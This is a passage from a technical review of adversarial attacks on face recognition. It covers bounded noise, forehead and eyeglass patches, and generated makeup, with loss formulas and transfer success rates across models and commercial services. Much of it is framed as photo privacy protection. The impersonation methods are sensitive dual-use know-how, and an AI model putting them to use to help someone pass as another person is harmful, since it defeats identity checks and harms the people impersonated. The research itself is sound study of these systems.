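On one set of 300 photographs, SSM-Attack dodged recognition 93.7 percent of the time on whole photographs and 82.5 percent on aligned crops, compared with 55.7 and 20.5 percent for MI-FGSM at ε = 16. On a larger set, its pictures were also closer to the originals, with an SSIM of 0.890 compared with 0.641 for MI-FGSM, and an LPIPS of 0.112 compared with 0.318. A variant of SSM-Attack with a uniform limit still scored 89.7 and 72.5 percent, so uneven limits account for only part of its lead. The attack's developers made these measurements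 themselves, although their paper's main finding is that the usual tests make most attacks, including this one, look more effective than they are.

### Smoother noise and generated noise

Attackers can also change the pattern of the noise. JPEG compression, which most pictures undergo before they appear on the web, discards fine detail first, including fine noise. In tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, compression at quality 50 cut MI-FGSM's dodging success from 55.9 to 35.5 percent, while SSM-Attack, whose noise is mostly low-frequency, lost less than half a percentage point.

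Filtering the fine detail out of a finished perturbation is simple, but it can also remove what made the perturbation work. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) instead changes the surrogate through *adversarial training*, which repeatedly adds the most damaging bounded noise to a network's training pictures so that the network learns to recognize them anyway. A network trained this way relies more on coarse structure, so its gradients produce smoother noise without any filtering.

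To see which detail mattered, they split face images into 112 frequency bands, removed them one at a time and measured the loss of recognition accuracy. The lowest 20 or so mattered most, but bands 20 to 40 also contributed, and JPEG mainly weakened those above 50. The fully trained surrogate made little use of the middle bands. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second one for less time and against weaker noise, so that it kept more of this detail, and combined the two. With L₁ and L₂ as the attacker's losses on the two networks, the one-step version of the noise is

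δ = ε · sign(gradient of (L₁ + λ · L₂)),

where λ sets the weight of the second network. This is an ensemble of two surrogates with the same architecture, which differ in the detail they use.

In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021), Yang, Dong and colleagues trained a generator to produce the noise. They gave it a photograph and the class they wanted the classifier to output. If the generator's raw output for one color value is r, the noise is ε · tanh(r), which stays within the bound without clipping because tanh lies between −1 and 1. They trained the generator until a surrogate classifier output the desired class. The trained generator can then produce noise for a new photograph in one pass.

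Since the generator has to work on many photographs, it can't easily overfit to one. With a single surrogate and any of 1,000 classes as the target, the method succeeded on an average of 29.1 percent of attempts across six other classifiers, well ahead of the gradient attacks of the time. When Yang and colleagues amplified the noise and gave it to a classifier without any photograph, the classifier labeled it as the target class with high confidence. Amplified MI-FGSM noise did not have this effect. The generator had apparently learned to draw faint features of the target class that other networks also detect. The main results are for everyday objects, where a class has many typical features, and a single person's face may have fewer.

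### Noise for protecting photographs

Several of the same researchers developed TIP-IM, which they presented in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (2021). It combines dodging and impersonation in one objective. If D is the distance between two embeddings, t a picture of another person and r a picture of the subject, TIP-IM looks for an altered photograph x′ that minimizes

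D(x′, t) − D(x′, r).

The first term pulls the photograph towards the other person and the second pushes it away from the subject. Minimizing only the first could leave a photograph that matches both people. The search must also stay within ε and satisfy a second constraint that keeps the altered photographs statistically close to natural ones. At every step, TIP-IM compares several candidates for the other person, ten in the version that Parlayıcı and colleagues tested, and follows the most promising one. This is easier than impersonating a particular person, since any of the ten will do.

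At ε = 12, TIP-IM dodged recognition on 42.9 percent of aligned crops, compared with about 14 percent for MI-FGSM at the same ε. Part of that lead comes from computing the noise on the aligned crop. In Yahn and colleagues' comparison of seven methods, TIP-IM had the best image quality by SSIM (0.92) and PSNR (33.2 decibels), but its LPIPS of 0.18 was worse than FaceCloak's 0.13.

TIP-IM has to compute new noise for every photograph, whereas FaceCloak computes one perturbation, or mask, that users can add to any photograph of themselves. FaceCloak needs a single photograph of the user, from which a face generator makes eight synthetic pictures with different poses, expressions and lighting. It then finds the least and the most similar faces in a collection, and over ten steps computes the mask so that it moves all eight pictures towards the least similar face and away from the most similar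 one.

The mask's noise limit, ε, varies across the image. It is 8 by default, but rises to 32 in boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth, and wherever the picture contains fine detail that can hide noise. A map learned during the search also strengthens or weakens the noise at each pixel.

Yahn and colleagues tested the masks on six recognition models: ArcFace, CosFace, SFace, MobileNet, SENet and IR50. One test set contained 500 people, with 10,000 pictures of strangers added to the collection. They counted a photograph as protected if the most similar picture in the collection showed somebody else. With ArcFace as the surrogate, FaceCloak protected 85.4 percent of photographs on average, compared with 79.8 percent for the best version of AdvCloak, an earlier method that needs many pictures of each user. ArcFace was also one of the six models tested, so that test may not be a true transfer,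 but leaving it out lowers FaceCloak's average only to 84.5 percent.

In the ablation, FaceCloak without any special treatment of particular pixels protected 76.6 percent of photographs, averaged over three surrogates. The boxes raised this to 85.8 percent, the learned map to 86.6 and the fine-detail rule to 86.8. The best AdvCloak results for the same surrogates average about 79.4 percent, so FaceCloak's lead on this test set depends on exceeding the limit of 8 that was supposed to apply to both methods. The boxes also add noise as well as moving it, and without a control that adds the same amount elsewhere, the ablation can't separate the two effects.

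On a second test set, of 500 celebrities, FaceCloak protected 81.0 percent of photographs without the special treatment, and AdvCloak protected about 66 percent. FaceCloak's figures in the main celebrity comparison match this basic version, not the full method's 87.5 percent. If the basic version was used there, the comparison was fairer than the description of the experiment suggests, and FaceCloak still did clearly better.

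### When the bound makes noise weak

The claim holds best for plain MI-FGSM at an ε of about 8. With three surrogates, the attack succeeds at dodging only 3.2 percent of the time, which is too low to be useful. Raising ε to 32 almost completely solves this problem, so the bound clearly matters for this attack. But the higher ε produces obvious grain, so someone who wants to post a presentable photograph may not be able to use it.

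Even the 3.2 percent partly reflects a demanding test. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared each altered photograph with its own original, so the similarity started at 1. To bring it below a threshold of 0.30, the noise has to rotate the embedding by about 73 degrees. In the earlier example, the system compared the woman's snapshot with a different picture, and a rotation of as little as 21 degrees was enough. The basic version of FaceCloak also had an ε of 8 and only one surrogate per mask, yet it protected 76.6 and 81.0 percent of photographs on its two test sets. Its test used other pictures of the same person and required only that a stranger rank first. Because both the attack and the test differ, the results don't show how much a better attack would gain at ε = 8, but they show that an ε of 8 doesn't rule out useful protection.

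For impersonation, the choice of surrogates can matter more than ε, as the DPA experiments showed with ε fixed at 10. A test with only the published MobileFace as surrogate would have suggested that noise doesn't work against IR152.

Success also depends on the unseen model. In Yahn and colleagues' table, MI-FGSM's impersonation success ranged from 27.1 percent on FaceNet to 70.6 percent on IRSE50. A version of FaceCloak that computes new noise for each photograph scored 65.5 percent on FaceNet and 97.5 percent on MobileFace. It used an ε of 12, again with up to 32 on selected pixels, so its results are weak evidence of what noise can do under a strict limit of 12. They suggest that noise can be effective when the attacker may exceed the usual limit on a small part of the face, which makes the attack more like a patch.

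## Adversarial patches

A patch attack is the same kind of search as a noise attack under a different constraint. With the mask M and patch content p defined earlier, and t again a picture of the target identity, impersonation on a surrogate f means finding the p that maximizes

cos( f((1 − M) · x + M · p), f(t) ).

For dodging, t is another picture of the subject, and the attacker minimizes this quantity instead.

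The attacker usually chooses a mask before the search begins, which fixes the patch's position, area and shape, so the search can change only the image on the patch. Common choices are a spectacle frame, a strip over the eyes and eyebrows, a rectangle on the forehead, and a respirator covering the nose and mouth.

### Covering and replacing features

A patch can remove an eyebrow or draw a different one a little higher up, but noise with ε = 16 can't do either. If the eyebrow's pixels have values around 60 and the skin around it has values around 170, the noise can lighten the eyebrow to 76 and darken the skin to 154, which still leaves an obvious eyebrow. The noise may still affect the embedding through patterns that people hardly see.

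Even an unoptimized patch can stop a face-recognition system from matching faces. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) put two such patches on foreheads in images from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). A plain rectangle stopped ArcFace from matching 2.3 percent of pairs and FaceNet from matching 15.9 percent. A patch showing part of a stranger's forehead raised these figures to 5.7 and 68.2 percent. FaceNet was evidently much more sensitive to another person's skin and hairline than to a blank area of the same size.

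The optimized patch is a single gray pattern intended to work on anyone's forehead. The search adds blurred blobs one at a time, keeping whichever of 32 random candidates lowers ArcFace's similarity scores most. The finished patch dodged ArcFace on 80.7 percent of pairs and FaceNet, which the search never used, on 86.4 percent. Not all of the FaceNet success reflects transfer, because the stranger's forehead had already reached 68.2 percent on that model without any surrogate. The search added more on SphereFace, another unseen model, where success rose from 58.1 to 98.9 percent.

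A patch's effect depends heavily on its position. Kaznacheev and colleagues found that trimming the patch from the top reduced its effect only slightly, but removing the lower edge, just above the eyebrows, almost eliminated it. *On adversarial patches* (2019), an earlier paper on attacking ArcFace, also reported that a forehead patch worked better for impersonation the closer it was to the eyebrows. In the same paper, nose patches less than about 4 centimeters high failed even when the researchers inserted them directly into the image file.

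In *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) experimented on 1,000 face images, computing patches at fixed positions near the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth. The patterns came to resemble altered versions of the features at those positions. A patch beside the left eye, for example, looked something like a differently shaped eye. When the researchers moved the finished patches around the face, each one worked only near the position for which they had computed it. Position apparently matters because the models respond to such a patch as a facial feature in its expected place, so a pattern that works over one eyebrow may be useless on the cheek.

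### Noise methods inside a mask

Xiao and colleagues tested patches as transfer attacks, without querying the target models. Their experiments are from 2021, so the success rates are out of date, particularly those for the commercial services Face++ and Aliyun. The comparison between methods is still useful because they used the same masks, surrogates and thresholds for all of them.

They computed each patch on one of three open models, ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet, and tested it on the other two and on the commercial services. The photographs came from LFW and from CelebA-HQ, which contains high-quality celebrity portraits. From each collection they chose 400 pairs of the same person for dodging and 400 pairs of different people for impersonation. They set each open model's threshold at the value that best separated 6,000 LFW pairs, half of which showed the same person. With 400 pairs, a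 success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so small differences could be due to chance.

Xiao and colleagues first ran existing noise attacks inside the mask, a method they call *transferable adversarial patches* (TAP). TAP-MIM uses MI-FGSM, and TAP-TIDIM adds input diversity and translation invariance. The search starts from the attacker's own face and takes 400 steps. They also limited how far the pixels inside the mask could move from their starting values to ε, so they could vary the size of the search space.

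These patches fooled their surrogates almost every time, but their success on other models depended on the starting image. With ArcFace as the surrogate, impersonation succeeded against CosFace on 36.8 percent of CelebA-HQ pairs. Starting the search from the target identity's face, with no other change to the method, raised this to 49.8 percent.

The other warning sign was that, on 200 LFW pairs, success on the unseen models rose as the allowed change, ε, increased to about 40, and then fell. This also helps explain the effect of the starting image. With ε = 40, a search starting from the attacker's face can't reach most of the images available to one starting from the target's face. With ε = 255 it can reach all of them, but it did worse than at 40 because the surrogate's score didn't rank the better solutions higher.

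A simple baseline shows how little this optimization achieved. Without using a surrogate, Xiao and colleagues cut the region covered by an eyeglass frame out of the target's photograph and pasted it onto the attacker's face. The table gives impersonation success rates (%) on CelebA-HQ with this eyeglass-frame mask. The optimized patches used ArcFace as the surrogate.

| Content of the frame | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
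|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's face, pasted | 47.3 | 37.0 | 30.0 | 24.3 | 9.0 |
| TAP-TIDIM, started from the attacker's face | 100.0 | 36.8 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 6.5 |
| TAP-TIDIM, started from the target's face | 100.0 | 49.8 | 34.3 | 25.3 | 7.5 |
| GenAP | 100.0 | 58.3 | 46.3 | 34.3 | 17.0 |

TAP-TIDIM starting from the attacker's face raised success on ArcFace from 47.3 to 100 percent over 400 steps of optimization, but it did no better than pasting on the four unseen systems. This is the strongest evidence for the common view that patches transfer poorly.

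### Patches made of face-like features

GenAP, short for *generative adversarial patch*, keeps the mask and the loss but takes the patch from a face generator. A generator h turns a list of numbers s, called a latent vector, into a picture of a face that need not belong to any real person. Instead of choosing the pixels p, the attacker chooses s and sets p = h(s), so the problem becomes finding the s that maximizes

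cos( f((1 − M) · x + M · h(s)), f(t) ).

Each step backpropagates the surrogate's gradient through the generator to update s. A small change in s alters many pixels together, perhaps thickening an eyebrow or changing the color of an eye. The search can't easily produce speckle that affects only one model, because a generator trained on faces rarely produces it.

GenAP beat both the other optimized patches and the pasted region, which shows the target's real features (last row of the table). GenAP therefore does more than copy the target; it searches for features that, combined with the rest of the attacker's face, produce an embedding close to the target's.

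GenAP's lead over TAP-TIDIM was larger for dodging. With ArcFace as surrogate, GenAP succeeded on 61.0 percent of CelebA-HQ pairs against CosFace and 93.8 percent against FaceNet, compared with 29.8 and 70.5 percent for TAP-TIDIM. With CosFace as surrogate and ArcFace as the unseen model, GenAP succeeded on 53.8 percent and TAP-TIDIM on 0.3 percent. The comparison may overstate GenAP's lead, however. According to the appendix, the TAP dodging attacks used ε = 255, which places no limit on the perturbation. Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of ε only for impersonation, where a limit of 40 worked much better, so a tighter limit might have improved the TAP results for dodging too.

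The additions that help noise attacks transfer did not reliably help patches. In the dodging tests with CosFace as the surrogate, adding input diversity and translation invariance to TAP reduced its success on FaceNet from 69.5 to 49.3 percent. With ArcFace as the surrogate and CosFace as the unseen model, adding input diversity to GenAP reduced its success from 61.0 to 50.5 percent.

Xiao and colleagues varied the generator and the search space to find out why GenAP works. All these tests measure impersonation, in percent, on CelebA-HQ with ArcFace as the surrogate.

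| Generator and search space | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 26.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trained on cars | 98.5 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| Trained on faces, Z space | 41.8 | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| Trained on faces, W space | 95.8 | 47.8 | 38.3 |
| Trained on faces, W+ space and fine detail | 100.0 | 58.3 | 46.3 |

The generator is StyleGAN2 throughout. Z is its original input, W is an intermediate form of that input, and W+ allows a separate version of W at each layer, which gives the search much more freedom. Z was too restrictive to fool even the surrogate reliably. The generator trained on cars had enough freedom to fool ArcFace 98.5 percent of the time, but its patches hardly worked on other models. They did worse than TAP-TIDIM, which uses no generator. A generator therefore helps a patch transfer only if it produces features that the recognition models have learned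 to compare.

With ArcFace as the surrogate, changing the mask from a spectacle frame to a respirator usually lowered the success rate but didn't change the ranking of GenAP and TAP-TIDIM. For impersonation of CelebA-HQ targets, GenAP's success rate fell from 58.3 to 48.5 percent on CosFace and from 46.3 to 30.3 percent on FaceNet. The region around the eyes was more useful to the attacker than the nose and mouth.

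Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of patch size only on image classifiers, using a square patch in the center of the picture. On pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, enlarging a TAP-TIDIM patch from 40 to 120 pixels a side raised its success rate on the surrogate from 50.1 to 100 percent, but its success rate on three unseen classifiers never exceeded 1.2 percent. When a generator drew objects of the desired class in the patch, the same enlargement raised success on the unseen classifiers from at most 0.1 percent to between 6.6 and 25.1 percent, though the larger patch covered 29 percent of the picture. If the same holds for faces, a larger patch helps only when it contains features that the unseen model responds to.

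### Patches that blend into the face

A GenAP patch may contain a convincing eye and still look out of place, because its loss does not require the skin tone, lighting or expression to match the surrounding face. *Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-guided Adversarial Inpainting* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2023) introduces Adv-Inpainting, which treats this as an *inpainting* problem, where a missing region is filled so that it fits its surroundings.

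One network extracts the pose and style of the attacker's photograph, and a face recognition model extracts the target's identity as an embedding. A modified StyleGAN combines them to fill the region inside the mask. At each location, an *attention map* sets how strongly the target's identity may alter the attacker's style, based on the surrounding image and what the generator has drawn so far. A second network then refines the result. Its loss penalizes visible jumps in brightness or color across the patch's edge, large perceptual differences from the original photograph, and distance between the result's embedding and the target's. Once trained, the two networks produce a patch without a new search for each pair of faces.

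The patch covers at most 50 by 100 pixels of a 256 by 256 pixel image, or 7.6 percent. The table gives the impersonation success rate in percent on LFW, with ArcFace as the surrogate model, followed by two measures of image quality. The scale of the LPIPS values is unstated, so they can only be compared within the table.

| Patch | CosFace | MobileFace | FaceNet | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
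| TIDIM | 25.5 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 134.0 | 84.6 |
| GenAP | 22.6 | 19.9 | 8.2 | 92.6 | 88.9 |
| Adv-Inpainting without the attention-guided layer | 29.8 | 28.1 | 34.6 | 77.6 | 65.5 |
| Adv-Inpainting without the refinement network | 35.7 | 30.8 | 37.4 | 85.3 | 72.7 |
| Full Adv-Inpainting | 40.6 | 35.5 | 43.0 | 72.8 | 58.4 |

In this method, the refinement network made the picture look more like the original and also improved transfer on all three models. But the loss term that required the patch to closely match the original pixels reduced its success, probably because it prevented the generator from drawing different features. The loss based on perceptual similarity improved the appearance while barely reducing transfer.

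The comparison with GenAP is less convincing. In this rerun, GenAP fooled its own surrogate only 75.7 percent of the time on LFW, whereas Xiao and colleagues reported 100 percent. Its success on FaceNet fell from 40.0 to 8.2 percent. The two papers may have used different versions of the recognition models and different mask shapes, but the lower success rate on the surrogate suggests that GenAP was poorly tuned in the later paper. There may also be copying errors, since GenAP's reported mean squared error on LFW, 75.65, is identical to its success rate on the surrogate. The comparisons between versions of Adv-Inpainting don't depend on these baselines.

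### Natural-looking patches and re-identification

A more recent experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, attacked re-identification, the task of finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. The evasion results appear to come from whole-body pictures of pedestrians, despite the word "Facial" in the title. The surrogate was OSNet, a small network designed for this task, and the unseen model was a ResNet-50.

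The researchers measured success by *mean average precision* (mAP), which describes how well a system ranks pictures for a given query. At each picture of the right person in the ranked list, one calculates the share of pictures up to and including that one that show the person. The average of those shares is 100 percent if all the correct pictures come first. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all queries, and an attacker who wants to evade recognition tries to lower it.

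| Patch | mAP on the surrogate | mAP on the unseen model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Random | 75% | 68% |
| Adversarial, unconstrained | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial, natural-looking | 5% | 43% |

The unconstrained patch transferred to the unseen model with no measurable loss. A random patch reduced that model's mAP by only 4 points, so covering part of the picture can't explain the result. To make a natural-looking version, Claudel and colleagues had their patch generator slightly modify an image's latent representation in a pretrained diffusion model. A fixed decoder then turned the result into the patch. This version worked well on the surrogate but much less well on the unseen model. The headings of the table's rank columns seem to be swapped. If so, the correct person still came first for 61 percent of the queries with the natural-looking patch.

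Making the patch three times smaller also removed most of the attack's effect, raising the mAP from 0.3 to as much as 60 percent. The paper doesn't specify whether "three times" refers to area or side length, or which model this test used.

With GenAP, Xiao and colleagues improved transfer by restricting the patch to the output of an image generator, while Claudel and colleagues lost transfer with a similar restriction. The restrictions have different purposes, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other. GenAP requires the patch to consist of facial features, whether or not it blends in. The diffusion-based patch has to look like a natural image, but a natural-looking patch, such as a printed logo on a shirt, can lack any features that the unseen model uses to distinguish one person from another.

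The test with the car generator supports this explanation. That generator also restricted the patch to what an image model could draw, and its patches did well on the surrogate but poorly on other models. Adv-Inpainting supports it too, because its patches blended into the face, contained facial features and transferred fairly well. However, nobody has compared the two restrictions in one experiment. Claudel and colleagues didn't try a patch made of body or clothing features, and they used different pictures, a different task and a different measure of success from Xiao and colleagues. Their natural-looking patch was also weaker on the surrogate than the unconstrained one, so part of its failure may just reflect a weaker attack.

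Two things may explain why their unconstrained patch transferred so well when TAP patches didn't. The surrogate and the unseen model were both trained on the Market-1501 dataset with the same objectives, so they may have been unusually similar. The attack also trained a network to produce patches for many pictures, with the patches distorted and placed at random positions during training, whereas TAP optimizes a single patch for one pair of faces. Training on many pictures probably prevented the kind of overfitting that Xiao and colleagues observed, just as it can for noise generators.

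Claudel and colleagues tested a patch for face impersonation, which succeeded 27 percent of the time against FaceNet on CelebA-HQ. They don't make clear whether the patch generator had trained against FaceNet, so this may not be a transfer result. On average, the patch raised the similarity to the target from 0.18 to 0.48 but lowered the similarity to the attacker only from 0.75 to 0.69, so the altered face was still more similar to the attacker than to the target.

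### When patches transfer poorly

Researchers still describe transfer as the weakness of patches. *SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists GenAP among the methods whose impersonation success remains limited because they don't transfer well enough. The paper uses this claim to motivate its own attack, which repeatedly queries the model under attack, but published impersonation figures largely support it. Even GenAP succeeded on only 17.0 percent of CelebA-HQ pairs against Aliyun with ArcFace as surrogate. When the altered face had to match the target more closely than anyone else in a set of 400 people, GenAP's impersonation success against CosFace fell from 58.3 to 34.3 percent.

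For dodging, the description is often wrong. GenAP patches computed on ArcFace dodged Face++ on 79.8 percent of CelebA-HQ pairs and Aliyun on 99.0 percent. Xiao and colleagues didn't include the success rate of an unoptimized frame, which these figures need as a baseline. TAP-TIDIM reached 73.5 percent on Aliyun but only 16.3 percent on Face++, so Aliyun may have failed easily with anything placed around the eyes, much as FaceNet did with a stranger's forehead.

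The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the type of patch. With FaceNet as surrogate, GenAP impersonated CelebA-HQ targets on only 27.5 percent of attempts against ArcFace and 24.5 percent against CosFace. Pasting in the target's face achieved 47.3 and 37.0 percent, which contradicts the paper's general statement that GenAP significantly outperforms pasting. FaceNet was also a poor surrogate in the dodging attack by Wei, Guo and colleagues, even though that attack adjusted its settings by querying the unseen model. Patches computed on FaceNet fooled a version of ArcFace only 16.9 percent of the time, while patches computed on that version of ArcFace fooled FaceNet 89.4 percent of the time. Because of the queries, these aren't pure transfer rates.

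Contrary to the common account, the patch format alone does not explain why patches transferred poorly. In Xiao and colleagues' main comparison, changing how the search filled the mask raised impersonation success on FaceNet from 27.3 to 46.3 percent, with the same mask, surrogate and threshold. Those experiments also used one surrogate at a time, a limitation that had made noise look weak too. When Wei, Guo and colleagues combined three surrogates, dodging success against a version of CosFace rose to 62.5 percent, from 33.5 percent with the best single surrogate. Some of that gain may come from using queries to adjust the weights given to the three models, which a pure transfer attacker can't do.

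## Adversarial makeup

GenAP made patches transfer better between models by using a face generator to create their contents. Makeup attacks also use a generator, but its output has to look like makeup on the subject's own face. Most of these attacks adapt *makeup transfer*, a photo-editing technique that copies makeup from one photo onto the face in another.

### Copying makeup between faces

In makeup transfer, the generator's output G(x, y) should show the person in the source photograph x wearing the makeup from the reference photograph y. Few photographs show one person in the same pose with and without a given style of makeup, so there is usually no correct answer to compare the output with. Researchers combine several indirect losses instead. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) use a typical set in *Protecting Facial Privacy*:

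- A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated pictures from real photographs. The generator's loss falls as the discriminator makes more mistakes.
- A makeup loss compares the output with a recolored copy of the source. In the copy, the colors of the lips, eye shadow and skin have the same distribution as in the reference, an adjustment known as histogram matching.
- A cycle-consistency loss, ‖G(G(x, y), x) − x‖₁, requires the generator to undo its own work. It applies the style of the original bare face to the made-up picture and has to arrive back at x. (The bars stand for the sum of absolute pixel differences.)
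- A self-reconstruction loss requires the generator to return a picture unchanged when that picture serves as both source and reference.

The last two protect the person's features, because a generator that reshaped the nose while adding lipstick would have trouble restoring the original.

### Adding the attack

Ordinary makeup transfer should leave the face recognizable. To turn it into an attack, researchers add the ensemble loss described earlier, which falls as the surrogates' embeddings of the output approach those of the target identity. In simplified form, the whole objective is

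L = λ_make · L_make + λ_adv · L_adv + λ_keep · L_keep,

where L_keep stands for the terms that preserve the source picture and each λ is a weight.

The loss terms conflict because different images minimize them. Suppose the reference shows dark red lipstick, and the target identity has a fuller lower lip than the subject. The makeup loss is lowest when the color stops at the edge of the subject's lip, but the attack loss may be lower if the color runs slightly past it. Training settles where the weighted gradients cancel. At that point, any small change that lowers the weighted attack loss raises the sum of the other weighted terms by at least as much, so the weights determine how much appearance the attacker trades for attack success.

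### Eye shadow

*Adv-Makeup* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) restricts the attack to the skin around the eyes. A generator adds eye shadow to that region, and a discriminator compares the result with real eye shadow. The generated pixels then replace the originals inside a mask, so the method is formally a patch attack.

A pasted region would leave a visible edge, so Yin and colleagues added blending losses. One keeps the differences between neighboring pixels close to those in the original picture outside the mask and to those in the generated eye shadow inside it. This preserves detail while letting the color shift to match the surrounding skin. Two others use an image classifier's internal features to keep the content and style of the result close to the source.

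To improve transfer, the method uses *meta-learning*, which rehearses the move to an unseen model during training. Two of the three surrogates supply trial updates, and the third tests them. With θ for the generator's parameters and Tᵢ for the attack loss on training model i, the trial update is

θ′ᵢ = θ − α · ∇Tᵢ(θ).

The method then measures the attack loss on the third model, T_test(θ′ᵢ). The actual update lowers Tᵢ(θ) + T_test(θ′ᵢ), summed over the two training models, together with the makeup losses. For a small α,

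T_test(θ′ᵢ) ≈ T_test(θ) − α · ∇T_test(θ) · ∇Tᵢ(θ),

so the method favors generators for which the two models' gradients point in similar directions. This is the kind of agreement that transfer depends on, although these gradients concern the generator's parameters instead of the pixels.

Meta-learning raised impersonation success only slightly over ordinary ensemble training, by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points (1.8 on average) across four unseen models and two datasets. Depending on the model, the full method succeeded in 6.0 to 22.0 percent of attempts on LFW and 23.3 to 63.7 percent on LADN, a collection of high-quality frontal portraits with and without makeup.

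### Makeup on the whole face

Hu and colleagues' method, AMT-GAN, transfers makeup to the entire face. During training, it randomly resizes its outputs or adds noise to them before computing the attack loss, so perturbations that these changes destroy do little to reduce the loss.

The attack interfered with cycle consistency. On the return trip, the generator receives a picture that it has just altered to mislead neural networks, and it is a neural network itself. It may misread the picture and fail to recover the original. Hu and colleagues therefore added a network H, which should remove the adversarial effect but keep the visible makeup. The cycle loss becomes

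‖H(G(H(G(x, y)), x)) − x‖₁,

with a matching term for the opposite direction. Without H, the pictures had false shadows and misplaced makeup, and their FID was 37.5 instead of 34.4. SSIM barely changed, at 0.781 without H and 0.787 with it.

Much of the pixel change in these pictures comes from the makeup, not the attack. PSGAN, an ordinary makeup-transfer method with no attack loss, had a PSNR of 18.1 decibels in the same comparison, slightly worse than AMT-GAN's 19.5. Its FID was better, at 27.7. PSNR therefore can't show how much the attack itself worsens appearance, and Hu and colleagues themselves consider the usual measures unsuitable for makeup.

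Hu and colleagues also compared AMT-GAN with Adv-Makeup. Adv-Makeup's pictures stayed much closer to the originals, with a PSNR of 34.5 decibels and an SSIM of 0.985. But on CelebA-HQ, it succeeded on 1.4 to 22.0 percent of attempts, depending on the unseen model, compared with 16.6 to 77.0 percent for AMT-GAN. Unaltered photographs already matched 1.1 to 12.7 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues attribute both the image quality and the weak attack to the small area that Adv-Makeup changes.

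Area probably matters, because a larger area gives the attacker more pixels whose effects can add up, and eye shadow can't alter the mouth or the color of the cheeks. The comparison doesn't isolate area, though, because the two methods also use different generators and training. GenAP's spectacle frames also cover only a small area around the eyes, yet they succeeded against FaceNet far more often than eye shadow did, though in an experiment with different thresholds. A frame can contain a redrawn eyebrow or eyelid, whereas eye shadow mostly recolors skin, so what the attacker is allowed to draw may matter as much as the area.

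How weak Adv-Makeup appears also depends on who measured it. Against FaceNet on LADN photographs, Yin and colleagues reported a 33.2 percent success rate, while Hu and colleagues reported 1.0 percent. Both set thresholds for a 1 percent false-accept rate, but Yin and colleagues used ten target identities and Hu and colleagues used four. That difference alone seems unlikely to explain the gap in success rates.

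Makeup transfer is harder when the two faces point in different directions, or when hair or shadow covers part of the reference. In *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) address this with 3DAM-GAN. It fits a three-dimensional model to each face and unwraps the surface into a flat map, much as one might peel a label off a jar. A surface point (x, y, z), with y pointing up, lands at

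v = α₁ · arctan(x/z) + β₁,  u = α₂ · y + β₂,

where the constants scale and center the map. Every position on the map stands for the same part of the face in every picture. The method can therefore repair hidden or shadowed makeup using the mirror image of the other half of the face. It transfers the makeup on the map and then renders the new surface on the source's original shape.

Lyu and colleagues argue that better makeup makes a better attack, because the attack is hidden in the makeup. Adv-Makeup shows that an image can score well on quality and still work poorly as an attack, but its quality scores reflect how little of the image it changes. Testing the argument would require comparing methods that change similar areas.

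### Makeup from text and from a reference

Later methods describe makeup with CLIP, a pair of networks that map pictures and texts to vectors in a common space, where a picture lies close to a text that describes it. These vectors represent content and style in general, unlike face recognition embeddings, which separate one person from another.

CLIP2Protect, which Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar introduced in 2023, works from a text prompt instead of a reference photograph. According to *Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it searches the latent space of a pretrained generator for a face that fits the prompt and misleads the surrogates, with an extra term to preserve the subject's identity. The search resembles GenAP's, except that the latent vector controls the whole face. A prompt such as "purple lipstick with purple eyeshadow" does not specify the exact shade, shape or intensity.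 Sun and colleagues found that CLIP2Protect struggled to produce the requested makeup and lost most of the image's details.

DiffAM specifies the makeup more precisely. Its generator is a *diffusion model*, a network trained to turn noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. DiffAM uses a deterministic version that can also run in reverse, so it can convert a photograph into a partly noisy version and then recover almost the same photograph. Fine-tuning the network changes the recovered photograph.

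The first stage removes the makeup from the reference y, since "without makeup" is easier to put into words than a particular style. Let E be CLIP's image network and E_text its text network. Fine-tuning produces a bare-faced version ŷ by minimizing

L_remove = 1 − cos(E(ŷ) − E(y), E_text("face without makeup") − E_text("face with makeup")).

This makes the change in the image's CLIP vector parallel to the difference between the two texts' CLIP vectors. Two more terms keep ŷ close to y, one in face recognition embedding and one in LPIPS distance.

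Sun and colleagues now have the same face with and without the makeup, so E(y) − E(ŷ) points from a bare face towards that particular makeup. The second stage fine-tunes another diffusion model to move the source photograph x in this direction. If x′ is the altered photograph, the direction loss is

L_dir = 1 − cos(E(x′) − E(x), E(y) − E(ŷ)).

The cosine ignores how far the picture moves. A pixel loss therefore controls the strength and color of the makeup in three regions of the face:

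L_px = ‖x′ − HM(x′, y)‖,

where HM(x′, y) is x′ after histogram matching to the reference. The total is

L = λ_MT · (λ_dir · L_dir + λ_px · L_px) + λ_adv · L_adv + λ_vis · (LPIPS(x′, x) + λ_ℓ1 · ‖x′ − x‖),

where L_adv is the ensemble loss over three surrogates. The last group penalizes every departure from the original photograph, including the makeup, so it opposes both other parts of the objective.

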